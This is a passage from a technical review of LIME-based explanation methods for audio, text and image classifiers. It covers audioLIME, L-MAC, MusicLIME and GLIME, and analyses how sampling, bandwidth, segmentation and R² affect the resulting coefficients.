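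The comparison with SoundLIME is hard to interpret because a separated instrument can contain much more sound than a spectrogram segment, so keeping the same number of instruments as segments may preserve more of the song. The paper's claim that SoundLIME is unsuited to waveform taggers is also too broad, since software can silence a time segment directly in the waveform.

In the same paper's two audio examples, the top units for "female vocalist" contained a woman singing, and those for "rock" contained drums and a distorted guitar. The paper concludes that the tagger "has learned the correct concepts". This overstates the evidence, because a tagger that responded to any high voice could also produce the "female vocalist" explanation.

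Haunschmid and colleagues also looked for patterns across songs, which is easier with instruments than with superpixels because every song is divided into the same units. They explained 478 three-second snippets from six songs that a third tagger had labelled "Hip-Hop". The vocals contributed most to high scores, and using the original studio tracks gave very similar results. The coefficients can't show whether the tagger responded to the vocals' rhythm, pitch or words, since muting the vocals removes all three.

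Chowdhury, Praher and Widmer used audioLIME to investigate why their network rated hip-hop songs as too positive in mood (*Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities*, 2021). The network first estimates seven qualities, such as melodiousness and rhythmic stability, then combines them linearly into a rating, so each quality's contribution is easy to read. Rhythmic stability raised the hip-hop ratings most, and audioLIME traced that quality mainly to the vocals. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too little rap and that the network treated rap's regular delivery as a sign of happiness.

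The researchers predicted that a network trained on more hip-hop would rely less on rhythmic stability, and retraining confirmed this. A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation that only sounds plausible. However, this prediction mostly tested the link between rhythmic stability and mood, which did not come from audioLIME. The researchers expected that the vocals might still matter after retraining, so the result is little evidence of whether audioLIME had identified the right source. The surrogates did fit well, with a median R² of 0.86.

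### What the adversarial test adds

Verena Praher, who was first author of *audioLIME* under an earlier name, later became more critical of trusting explanations because they match what people expect. She and her colleagues cite *audioLIME* as an example of this. In their adversarial test, they instead introduced a known cause for the model's output by slightly changing the recording so that a singing-voice detector gave the wrong answer.

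Adding the change in only LIME's top three blocks often failed to reproduce the error. Adding it in every block with a positive coefficient reproduced 86% to 91% of the errors in which the detector reported singing that was not there, but only 44% to 49% of those in which it missed real singing. When the same number of blocks was chosen by where the change was strongest, the figures rose to 98% to 99% for false singing and 55% to 74% for missed singing. LIME therefore missed relevant blocks even when every block with a positive coefficient was included. Changing to another explainer may not help, since LIME had done better than its competitors in a similar test on images.

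The test shows that LIME can find an obvious cause and still miss a subtle one, so the drum experiment is insufficient. The test used rectangular blocks, so it does not measure audioLIME's error rate. Repeating it with separated sources would be difficult because the separator would also process the altered recording, and might spread the planted change across several sources or remove it.

### Unknown sources and leakage

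audioLIME can only score sources that the separator can produce. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, in *Listen to Interpret*, object that it therefore suits few applications, because someone must know in advance which meaningful sources a recording contains. That is reasonable for a pop song but not for a street recording with dogs, engines and alarms. Even in music, a separator with five outputs puts a trumpet and a saxophone together under "other", and they share one coefficient.

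*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) points out that source separation does not work on RAVDESS, a collection of emotional speech, because each recording has a single source, one person speaking. If the recording were not also divided into time segments, audioLIME would have only one unit to switch on and off, and its coefficient would only compare the full recording with silence.

Newer separators accept a text prompt, such as "sirens", so the list of sources need not be fixed. The user still has to think of the right prompt, and would not think to name a sound they don't suspect the model of using as a shortcut. Shoda and colleagues add that a prompt may not be specific enough to describe what is normal in a particular place.

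Separators also sometimes put part of one instrument's sound in another's track. If 80% of the drum sound goes to the drum track and 20% to the bass track, muting the drum track leaves a faint copy of the drums. LIME may then give the bass track some credit for the output of a detector that responds only to drums. How much credit depends on how sensitive the detector is.

| Detector's score | Coefficient of drum track | Coefficient of bass track |
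|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the drum sound present | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 if at least 30% of the drum sound is present, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if at least 10% of the drum sound is present, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The table assumes every mask has the same weight. In the last row, either track is enough to trigger the detector, so the bass gets as much credit as the drums even though the detector ignores bass. R² doesn't measure this problem, and in the first row the surrogate would fit perfectly. Listening to the bass track might reveal the leaked drums, but a sensitive classifier may respond to sound that people hardly notice. Where the original tracks exist, comparing explanations made with and without the separator is a better check.

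Leakage can cause false alarms in the kind of system that Shoda and colleagues study. Their detector separates unusual sounds from the normal background and raises an alarm if the unusual part has enough energy, so ordinary speech that leaks into that part can set it off. An advantage of this design is that a guard hears the same sound that determined the score, and can therefore hear the leak.

### Explainers trained to extract the evidence

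Other methods train a network to produce a listenable explanation and don't need a list of named sources. They use the classifier's internal layers, so unlike audioLIME, they are not model-agnostic, and each classifier needs its own trained explainer.

Listen to Interpret (L2I), by Parekh and colleagues, learns a dictionary of 80 to 100 frequency patterns from training recordings. For each new recording, it estimates when each pattern is active and how much it contributes to the class, then plays the most important ones. Fifteen people rated how well the extracts matched the relevant part of ten city recordings. They preferred L2I to SoundLIME for music, dogs and alert signals, but not for machinery impacts, where they preferred SoundLIME.

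Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced L-MAC, which learns to mark the important parts of a spectrogram. Its training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(M\odot X),y\bigr)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f((1-M)\odot X),y\bigr)+R(M),$$

where $X$ is the spectrogram, $M$ the network's mask, $\odot$ multiplication point by point, and $y$ the class that the classifier $f$ predicted. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier is confident of that class. The first term therefore rewards keeping the evidence, the second rewards removing it from the rest, and $R$ favours small masks. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between keeping and removing. LMAC-TD, the version by Mancini and colleagues that produces a waveform directly, adds parts of a separation network.

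The table compares them on mixtures of two environmental sounds. The first column gives the share of explanations that the classifier assigned to the original class when the explanation was its only input. The second gives the share on which it was more confident than on the full recording. The last gives the average fall in the class score after removing the explanation.

| Method | Same class | More confident | Fall after removal |
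|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 14% | 0% | 0.07 |
| L2I | 35% | 5% | 0.20 |
| L-MAC | 81% | 61% | 0.39 |
| LMAC-TD | 87% | 60% | 0.41 |

L-MAC and LMAC-TD are about equally faithful by these measures, and L-MAC raised the classifier's confidence more on average. On recordings with added white noise, L-MAC preserved the class slightly more often (86% against 83%), although Mancini and colleagues write that LMAC-TD did better on that measure.

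Mancini and colleagues report a much larger lead on ordinary test recordings, where LMAC-TD preserved the class in 91% of cases and L-MAC in 42%. An averaging error probably explains most of this gap. In the L-MAC paper, most results for these recordings are about half the results for mixtures, whatever the method or measure. For a simple gradient map, for example, the measure of how widely an explanation spreads over the spectrogram falls from about 11 to 5.5. The LMAC-TD paper reuses L-MAC's low values, but its own results do not show the same halving. Doubling L-MAC's 42% gives 84%, which is much closer to 91% and in line with the results for mixtures.

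All these tests favour L-MAC and LMAC-TD because their training optimises nearly the same quantities. A network trained this way might also find masks that make the classifier confident for reasons unrelated to its original decision. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that classifiers can infer a class from the shape of a mask. One version of LMAC-TD did not use the classifier's internal layers when explaining a recording and still preserved the class in 82% of mixtures.

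Two further checks support L-MAC. Its masks changed when Paissan and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, while those of Grad-CAM, a gradient method, hardly changed. Accuracy fell faster when the classifier was retrained without the parts L-MAC marked than when it was retrained without random parts. This shows that the marked parts are useful for recognising the class, though the original classifier may have used others.

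Listeners gave a single score, up to 100, for both sound quality and how well the explanation matched the predicted class. On five mixtures, 15 people gave L-MAC an average of 64.0 and L2I 50.8. Extra training for better sound raised L-MAC's score to 67.2 but lowered the share of explanations that preserved the class from 81% to 74%. In the other study, 19 people preferred two of the three LMAC-TD versions to L-MAC. A clean extract of a barking dog would score well in either study even if the classifier had relied on the echo instead.

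None of these experiments included audioLIME, so they do not show which approach is more faithful. audioLIME is the obvious choice when the user cannot access the classifier's layers or wants to hear sounds that count against a class. L-MAC can isolate part of a sound that a separator would keep whole. But the classifier is not guaranteed to make the same prediction from L-MAC's extract as from the original audio, as Shoda and colleagues point out, and on the mixtures the two predictions differed about one time in five.

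### Lyrics and audio in one surrogate

Some music classifiers read the lyrics as well as the audio. *MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) explains such a classifier with a single linear surrogate. It divides the audio into ten time segments and each segment into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, which makes 40 units. It then adds one unit for each word in the lyrics, draws masks over all the units together, and fits the surrogate to 5,000 perturbed copies.

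The classifier combines a text transformer with an audio spectrogram transformer (AST). Using both inputs raised accuracy on nine genres to 57.3%, from 53.8% with audio alone and 45.1% with lyrics alone. For nine emotions, adding lyrics to the audio raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%. In MusicLIME's explanations, sounds likewise dominated the emotion predictions, while both inputs mattered for genre.

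To describe a whole genre, the researchers averaged the absolute coefficients of each feature:

$$I_{cj}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}{\text{number of songs in } S_c \text{ with } W_{ij}\neq 0},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of songs that the classifier assigned to class $c$ and $W_{ij}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in song $i$. Words dominated the top ten features for hip hop, sounds dominated for punk, and pop had a mixture.

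This average favours rare words because it counts only songs in which the feature has a coefficient. A slang word that occurs in one song with a coefficient of 0.08 scores higher than drums that average 0.05 across 14 songs, although the evidence for the drums is much stronger. The combined analysis used 128 songs, or about 14 per genre if they were evenly spread, so many words probably occurred only once or twice. Among hundreds of such words, some will get large coefficients by chance.

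Sotirou and colleagues tried a second average that gives less weight to features important for many classes. They rejected it for the combined model because it ranked sounds too low. They argued that vocals can matter to several genres for different reasons. This is sensible, but they had no independent measure of how much the classifier relied on sound, so the apparent balance between words and music depends partly on the choice of average.

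### Comparing a word with a sound

Sotirou and colleagues say that using one surrogate for lyrics and audio allows "a direct comparison" of the two. Their coefficients are comparable in a narrow sense, because they measure changes in the same score. If a word has a coefficient of 0.02 and a drum segment has one of 0.01, deleting the word has twice the average effect of muting the segment, but this doesn't mean that lyrics matter more than music.

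Suppose revealing all the lyrics raises a score by 0.4 and revealing all the audio raises it by another 0.4, with every part contributing equally within each input. Each of the 40 sounds then gets a coefficient of 0.01. If the song has 20 distinct words, each word gets 0.02, so the top ten are all words. With 200 distinct words, each gets only 0.002 and the top ten are all sounds, even though the classifier relies equally on lyrics and audio in both cases.

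Adding up the coefficients for each input corrects this example, since both totals are 0.4. Adding them up fails when units can replace one another, as the harmonics of a note can. If any one of ten vocal segments is enough to recognise a singer's style, each gets a coefficient of 1/512. Their total is about 0.02, whereas a single decisive word would get a coefficient of 1.

MusicLIME also hides the two kinds of input differently, removing words from the text but replacing sounds with silence, which may itself affect an audio network's prediction. García-Peguinho and colleagues tested an AST on 1,100 clips after setting the whole spectrogram to zero, and it predicted "Silence" with an average confidence of 0.61. Filling the spectrogram with each frequency's average level usually produced "Mains hum", and filling it with noise usually produced "White noise". A genre classifier has no class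 for silence, so its output for a silent copy has to favour some genre. This can affect the coefficients of sounds differently from those of words.

They also hid parts of the clips and tracked the scores of all 527 classes. Depending on the network and fill, 41% to 77% of the change in scores did not lie on the straight line between the scores for the fully hidden clip and those for the original. LIME explains one class at a time, so it cannot show most of this. But some of the change is legitimate, because a clip with only its drums left should score higher for "drum kit".

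The lyrics and the vocals also overlap. Deleting "street" from the text leaves the singer's "street" in the audio, so if a classifier can use either one, both may appear unnecessary. The MusicLIME paper says that the method shows how lyrics and audio interact, but it can't, because a linear surrogate has no term for interactions.

A partial remedy is to divide each input into the same number of units. *MM-SHAP* (2022) does this for images and text by changing the size of the image patches. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) adapts MM-SHAP to language models that answer questions about music. For a ten-second clip and 100 text tokens, it divides the audio into 100 windows of 100 milliseconds each. It then adds up the absolute importance scores separately for audio and text. Audio accounted for 23% of the total in Qwen-Audio and 50% in MU-LLaMA,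 although Qwen-Audio answered more questions correctly.

Equal numbers at least give random errors the same number of chances to inflate each total. But the length of the question then determines the length of the audio windows, which Morais and Fuentes warn may be too short to contain anything meaningful. They also say that choosing a neutral replacement for audio is an open problem.

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) changes the surrogate instead. It measures distance separately for each input, as the share of its units that a mask hides, so an input with many units does not dominate the proximity weights. A penalty adjusted for group size then selects whole inputs as well as single units. However, LEMON ranks each input by the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Splitting an input into four times as many equal units would halve this value if the units' effects add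 up. Qin and colleagues list a correction for such differences in scale as future work. They tested LEMON on images, text and patients' vital signs, but not on audio.

To compare only the overall importance of lyrics and music, the classifier can be run four times, with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither. This avoids the problem of unit numbers. Suppose the scores are 0.9 with both, 0.3 with either one, and 0.1 with neither. Lyrics and audio then each get a coefficient of 0.4. Each adds only 0.2 on its own, but together they add 0.8, so half of the total effect comes from the combination. The result still depends on what replaces the missing lyrics and audio.

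## How the perturbed copies are drawn and weighted

If lyrics and audio are each kept or removed whole, there are only four possible masks, so the classifier can run on all of them. With sixty words or image regions there are about 10¹⁸, so LIME draws a sample of masks instead. It then weights each perturbed copy by its proximity to the original. Both the sampling and the weighting affect the coefficients, and the default sampler for images differs from the one for text.

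### The defaults for text, images and audio

For text, the LIME package makes 5,000 copies. For each copy, it chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to the total equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. For images, it makes 1,000 copies and gives each region a 50% chance of being hidden in each copy.

Ribeiro and colleagues described a single sampler for all kinds of data. It randomly chooses how many units to keep, and then which ones. The package follows that description for text but not for images, and it also measures distance differently.

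| | 2016 paper | Package, text | Package, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Random number of units, then the units | Random number of words, then the words | A coin flip per region |
| Distance | Cosine for text, Euclidean for images | Cosine between masks, times 100 | Cosine between masks |
| Weight at distance $D$ | $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ | $\exp(-D^2/(2\nu^2))$ | $\exp(-D^2/(2\nu^2))$ |
| Default width | None in the formula | 25 | 0.25 |

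*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* points out that the text code multiplies the distance by 100, so a width of 25 for text is equivalent to 0.25 for images. The two are easy to mix up. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the package's image code, has a default width of 25, which gives every copy a weight above 0.999. If the LIME-LLM experiment used its width of 0.75 with the package's text distance, a 20-word sentence had a weight of 0.003 with one word missing and below 10⁻¹⁰ with two missing. The explanation would then have depended almost entirely on copies with at most one word missing.

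Audio versions mostly resemble the image version. For SoundLIME, Mishra and colleagues hid segments at random and used LIME's kernel with cosine distance. The short *audioLIME* paper used 16,384 perturbed copies. Haunschmid and colleagues ran the classifier on every possible mask, which is equivalent to drawing masks with an unlimited number of fair coin flips.

Other libraries have their own defaults. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, perturbs each word with probability 0.5 and makes only 100 copies. DEEL-AI's *Lime*, for images, makes 150 copies and uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. Two explanations labelled "LIME" may therefore come from different samples, and a paper that reports neither the sampler nor the number of copies is hard to reproduce.

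### Lightly edited texts and half-hidden pictures

With the package's cosine distance, a copy's weight depends only on the share of units that its mask hides. If the mask hides a share $t$ of $d$ units, its cosine similarity to the all-ones vector is

$$\frac{d(1-t)}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d(1-t)}}=\sqrt{1-t}.$$

The distance is one minus this value, which gives the weight

$$\psi(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

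With the default $\nu=0.25$, a copy with a tenth of its units hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden has a weight of 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden has a weight of 0.02.

In a text of 60 distinct words, the sampler deletes six or fewer in one copy out of ten, or about 500 of the 5,000. These lightly edited copies have high weights, which add up to about a fifth of the total. In a picture with 60 regions, a coin flip decides whether each region is hidden, and only about one copy in 20 billion has six or fewer hidden. Around 95% of copies have between 23 and 37 hidden regions, and even the least altered of 1,000 copies typically has 17 or 18.

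Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the sample to include copies both near the original and far from it, so that the weights could favour the near ones. When an image has many regions, the sample contains no near copies except the original itself. In an image of 60 regions, a copy with 23 hidden regions has a weight of 0.69 and one with 37 has a weight of 0.31, so the weights lower the average number of hidden regions only from 30 to about 29. In a text of 60 words, they lower the average number of deleted words from about 30 to 18.

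An image explanation describes how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing. The choice of fill matters more as a result, because a network may classify a half-blackened photograph as a crossword puzzle. A smaller bandwidth would put most of the weight on the few copies that happen to have fewer hidden regions, which would make the coefficients noisier without making the explanation more local. Keeping each region with a higher probability, as in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, works better.

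### Units that matter only together

The two samplers also give different coefficients to units that must all be present for a classifier to give a high score. Suppose the score is 1 if $p$ particular units are all present and 0 otherwise, and the bandwidth is so wide that all copies have equal weight.

For images, the coin flips are independent, so a region's coefficient is the mean score with the region present minus the mean score with it hidden. When one of the needed regions is present, the other $p-1$ are all present with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. When it is hidden, the score is always 0. The coefficient is therefore

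$$\beta_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

Garreau and Mardaoui checked this with their shape detector on a handwritten digit. In five runs of 1,000 copies each, regions that contained part of the shape got coefficients close to the formula's values.

For a long text, the sampler works almost as if it drew a share $u$ between 0 and 1 and then kept each word with probability $u$. All $p$ words survive with probability

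$$\int_0^1 u^p\,du=\frac{1}{p+1}.$$

The words in a copy are therefore not independent. A copy that contains one particular word has probably lost few words, so it is also more likely to contain the others. Even an irrelevant word is present more often when the classifier fires, and the regression has to correct for this. The covariance of a word with the score measures how far the two rise and fall together. It is $\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{2(p+1)}$ for a needed word and $\frac{1}{p+2}-\frac{1}{2(p+1)}$ for an irrelevant one, so the difference is

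$$\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}=\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

To turn this into a difference between coefficients, the regression divides it by the variance of one word's presence minus the covariance between two words, which is $\frac14-\frac1{12}=\frac16$. In a long text the coefficients of irrelevant words are close to zero, which gives the earlier formula

$$\beta_{\text{text}}\approx\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

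for each needed word. The same quantities give the share of variation that the surrogate can reproduce, which is $R^2=p/(2^p-1)$ for images and about $3/(p+2)$ for text.

| Units needed together | Image coefficient | Image R² | Text coefficient | Text R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
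| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The default weights widen the gap between the text and image coefficients. In a long text, they raise the coefficient to about 0.63 for two words and 0.23 for five, because copies with few deletions get more weight. In an image with 60 regions, they hardly change the coefficients.

Small coefficients are also harder to tell apart from noise. If a classifier responds only when eight particular regions out of 60 are all present, it responds to only about four of 1,000 copies. Each of the other 52 regions has a one in 16 chance of being present in all four, so about three irrelevant regions will look as important as the eight that matter. If a classifier responds only when eight particular words of a long text are all present, it responds to about 550 of 5,000 copies, and an irrelevant word is very unlikely to be present in all of them. Low, scattered coefficients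 in an image explanation may therefore mean that the classifier combines many regions rather than ignoring them.

Keeping more of the picture helps, as it did for phonemes. When the prediction requires five regions, keeping each region with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the coefficient from 0.06 to 0.24.

In a quarter of the copies, the text sampler deletes more than three quarters of the words. The classifier still has to process these copies, even though their weights are below 0.14.

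### Different runs and different explanations

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations of text vary when neither the text nor the classifier changes. They used between 1,000 and 7,000 copies to explain predictions by BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and compared the results with explanations from the default 5,000. Similarity averaged 82.0% and 84.0% on two sets of shorter texts, and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, which are longer.

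These figures probably overstate the variation that a user would see with the default of 5,000 copies. They come from runs of different sizes, not repeated runs at the default, and the explanations varied more with fewer copies. For the film reviews, small changes in sample size made a large difference below about 4,000 copies. Burger and colleagues warn that some earlier work used only 500, which makes LIME look less stable than it is at its default.

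For audio, explanations still varied between runs at 50,000 copies, the number Mishra and colleagues considered enough for SoundLIME. The top-three lists from five runs on the same excerpt typically contained four different segments in total, probably because segments with nearly equal coefficients kept changing places. If so, part of the problem is reporting a fixed number of segments, since a list of three doesn't show that the third and fourth are almost tied.

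Theory gives little practical help with choosing the number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee for images contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth. Their guarantee for text is even weaker, because it contains $e^{10/\nu^2}$ and the ninth power of the number of words. They think the difference comes from the proofs and is no reason to use fewer copies for images. The package nevertheless makes a fifth as many copies for an image as for a text, although images often have more units. A picture with 100 regions gets ten copies per coefficient, while a review with 50 distinct words gets 100.

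For an image with up to nine regions or a text with up to twelve words, running the classifier on every mask takes fewer queries than the default sample and removes the randomness. For text, each mask then needs an extra weight equal to the probability that the sampler would have drawn it. Without that weight, the result follows the image formula. With more regions or words, repeating the explanation with a few random seeds at least shows which coefficients are stable.

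### Bandwidth and sign

The choice of bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one example from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the coefficient of "came" was negative at $\nu\approx0.1$ and positive above 0.2. More copies would not resolve this, because a narrow bandwidth measures the effect of deleting the word from a nearly complete text, while a wide one also includes its effect in fragments. In the three-word example, "good" changed from −0.3 to +0.05 for the same reason.

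The paper identifies no principled way to choose $\nu$ and describes the default as unsatisfactory in many respects. ELI5's *LIME* documentation also warns that a different neighbourhood size can lead to opposite explanations. The classifier's scores do not depend on the bandwidth, so the user can test for this by refitting the surrogate at several bandwidths without running the classifier again. A word whose weight changes sign between reasonable bandwidths should not be reported as evidence for or against the class.

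### GLIME

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute much of LIME's instability to copies with tiny weights. The package's ridge regression includes a fixed penalty on large coefficients. If almost all copies have weights near zero, the penalty outweighs the data and pulls every coefficient towards zero, so chance largely determines how the coefficients rank.

Their solution builds the weights into the sampler. GLIME-Binomial draws each mask with a probability proportional to the weight LIME would have given it, then counts all copies equally. They use a weight of $\exp(-s/\sigma^2)$ for a copy with $s$ hidden regions. This is a product of one factor per hidden region, so the sampler can keep each region independently with probability

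$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

With enough copies, the coefficients approach LIME's, but most of the classifier's running time is no longer spent on copies with very little weight.

Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and used the Jaccard coefficient to compare the top 20 regions across seeds. At a width of 0.25, LIME's coefficient was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher throughout. On 100 IMDb reviews, GLIME-Binomial was more stable than LIME at every width.

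However, the version of LIME that failed so badly on images did not use the package's default settings. Tan and colleagues switched the distance to Euclidean, as the 2016 paper recommends for images, but kept the width of 0.25 that the package combines with cosine distance. In a picture with 20 regions, a copy with half of them hidden then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, compared with 0.50 under the package's own distance. A user would get this version only by changing one of the two settings without the other.

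GLIME-Binomial's stability at that width is also suspect. The next table shows how often its formula hides a region and the reported agreement between runs of 1,024 copies.

| Width σ | Probability of hiding a region | Agreement of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.661 |

At a width of 0.25, the sampler hides about one region in nine million. For a picture with 40 regions, all 1,024 copies would most likely be identical to the original, leaving no variation to fit the surrogate to. If the experiment used the package's kernel, which halves the exponent, the sampler would hide a region only about 14 times across all the copies, so most regions would never be hidden. In either case, near-perfect agreement at this width is not evidence of a good explanation.

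The last row is a better guide to ordinary LIME. At a width of 5, a half-hidden copy of a 40-region picture has a weight of 0.45, close to the package's 0.50, and GLIME-Binomial is almost equally likely to keep or hide each region. An agreement of 0.661 means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 regions. Two random lists of 20 regions would share about ten and score 0.33, so the explanations are far from arbitrary, but several regions in each list are there by chance.

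GLIME-Binomial is probably most useful at intermediate widths. At a width of 1, it hides about a quarter of the regions, so its copies resemble the original more than LIME's do, and the agreement is slightly better than with coin flips. This directly addresses the problem of half-hidden pictures, which a weighting function cannot fix when the sample contains no lightly altered copies.

Tan and colleagues also say that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. They compare upper limits on the number of copies each method needs for $d$ regions. LIME's limit grows with $2^{8d}$ and GLIME-Binomial's with $d^5$, but an upper limit does not show that LIME needs that many copies. Garreau and Mardaoui's limit for LIME with the package's cosine weights and no ridge penalty does not grow exponentially with the number of regions.

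Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no fill. Its agreement between runs was about 0.91 at all four widths. LIME's coefficients measure the effect of hiding a region, but GLIME-Gauss's measure the response to small disturbances, so like a gradient they can miss a region that a confident network relies on.

Tan and colleagues also asked people, ten in each part of the study, to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96 on how well the explanation matched the participants' own understanding. For wrong predictions, GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33 on how much the explanation helped to account for the error. The second gap is large, but participants could only judge whether a reason looked plausible, since nobody knew the true cause of the errors.

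### Checking the fit with R²

A stable explanation can still be wrong if the surrogate fits badly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* makes this point in a study of networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Two of its three explanation methods, a gradient method and one that masks small patches, get their importance scores directly from the network. LIME instead fits a surrogate to the network and interprets the surrogate's coefficients. If the fit is poor, the coefficients describe a model that behaves differently from the network, and the researchers say such coefficients cannot count as explanations. They therefore check the surrogate's R² for every image.

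Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is. R² is one such estimate, but it needs careful interpretation because it depends on the sampler as well as the classifier. A rule that requires three units to be present together gives an R² of 0.43 with the image sampler and 0.60 with the text sampler, so no single threshold suits both.

R² also rises with the number of units, even if the surrogate has learned nothing. When the scores are pure noise, an ordinary regression with $d$ coefficients fitted to $n$ copies has an average R² of about $d/n$. For 60 regions, this is 0.06 with the package's 1,000 copies and 0.40 with DEEL-AI's 150. For the authenticity study's maximum of 150 regions and 1,200 copies, it is about 0.13. Unequal weights raise these values because they reduce the effective number of copies, and the ridge penalty lowers them somewhat.

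A user can remove this inflation by drawing a few hundred new masks, running the classifier on the resulting copies, and calculating the surrogate's R² on those copies alone. A low value is a good reason to reject the explanation, but a high value is weaker evidence in its favour, as the adversarial test on singing-voice detectors showed.

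## When the units do not match what the model uses

LIME can score only the units it starts with, but a classifier may use evidence that crosses their borders, appears in several of them or belongs to none. Generating more perturbed copies doesn't help, because every copy keeps or hides the same units. The calculations below assume that LIME keeps each region with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and weights all copies equally. This is close to the package's default for images with many regions.

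### A cue split over several units

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if a whole shape is visible and 0 otherwise, and the segmentation cuts the shape into $p$ regions. Since the classifier needs all of them, each gets the coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$ derived earlier. The coefficients are equal, and Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided between the regions. But with more than two regions, the coefficients add up to less than the 1 that a single region containing the whole shape would get, though the shortfall is smaller with the text sampler.

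| Units that share the cue | Coefficient of each image region | Total for an image | Total for a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Splitting can also change which region ranks first. Suppose a visible product name adds 0.8 to the score and a visible logo adds 0.2. If the name falls across five regions, each gets 0.8/16 = 0.05, while the logo, in a region of its own, gets 0.2. The logo then ranks first, although the name adds four times as much to the score.

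Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the coefficient halves even if only a very small part of the shape falls into a second region. Moving a boundary by one pixel can therefore lower a coefficient from 1 to 0.5. If four neighbouring regions each contain a sliver, the region with nearly all of the shape gets 1/16. Their detector fails as soon as one pixel of the shape goes dark, but a trained network usually tolerates the loss of a sliver, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

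### The same cue in several places

A cue may also occur $p$ times, with any one occurrence enough for the classifier. For a very wide bandwidth, Garreau and Mardaoui give the coefficient of region $j$ as

$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr),$$

which is twice the difference between the average score when region $j$ is present and the average score over all copies. If any one region is enough, the score is always 1 when region $j$ is present. Over all copies, it is 0 only when all $p$ regions are missing, which has probability $1/2^p$. The coefficient is therefore

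$$\beta_j = 2\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^p}\right)\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

Each region gets the same coefficient whether the classifier needs all $p$ regions or just any one of them, so a user cannot distinguish the two cases from the coefficients. R² is identical too. The average score of the copies does differ; with three regions, it is 7/8 if any one is enough and 1/8 if all are necessary. The surrogate's intercept reflects this difference (0.5 against −0.25), but a highlighted picture doesn't show the intercept, and in a real picture other evidence also affects it.

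The match is a consequence of the fair coin. If LIME keeps each region with probability $q$, the coefficient is $q^{p-1}$ when the classifier needs all the regions and $(1-q)^{p-1}$ when it needs only one. With three regions, this gives:

| Probability of keeping a region | All three needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

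Keeping more of the picture makes the copies more realistic and helps with split cues, but it makes repeated cues almost disappear from the explanation. Running LIME at both 0.3 and 0.7 would distinguish the two cases. Two extra queries are enough to test a single region. If hiding only that region destroys the prediction, the classifier needs it. If showing only that region preserves the prediction, the region is sufficient, although a picture with everything else hidden is a strange input.

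Repeated cues do occur in trained networks. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 square patches. They searched for minimal sets of patches that, shown alone, kept the network VGGNet's confidence at 90% or more of its level for the full picture. With their most thorough search, 18% of the photographs had between two and four such sets with no patch in common. The paper also reports that photographs had 1.87 sets on average and most often had two, which conflicts with its finding that 79% had only one. Even by the lower figure, nearly one photograph in five contains a repeated cue, though some of these cues may come from the fill. The researchers hid patches with either zeros or a heavy blur, and a blurred background can still contribute evidence.

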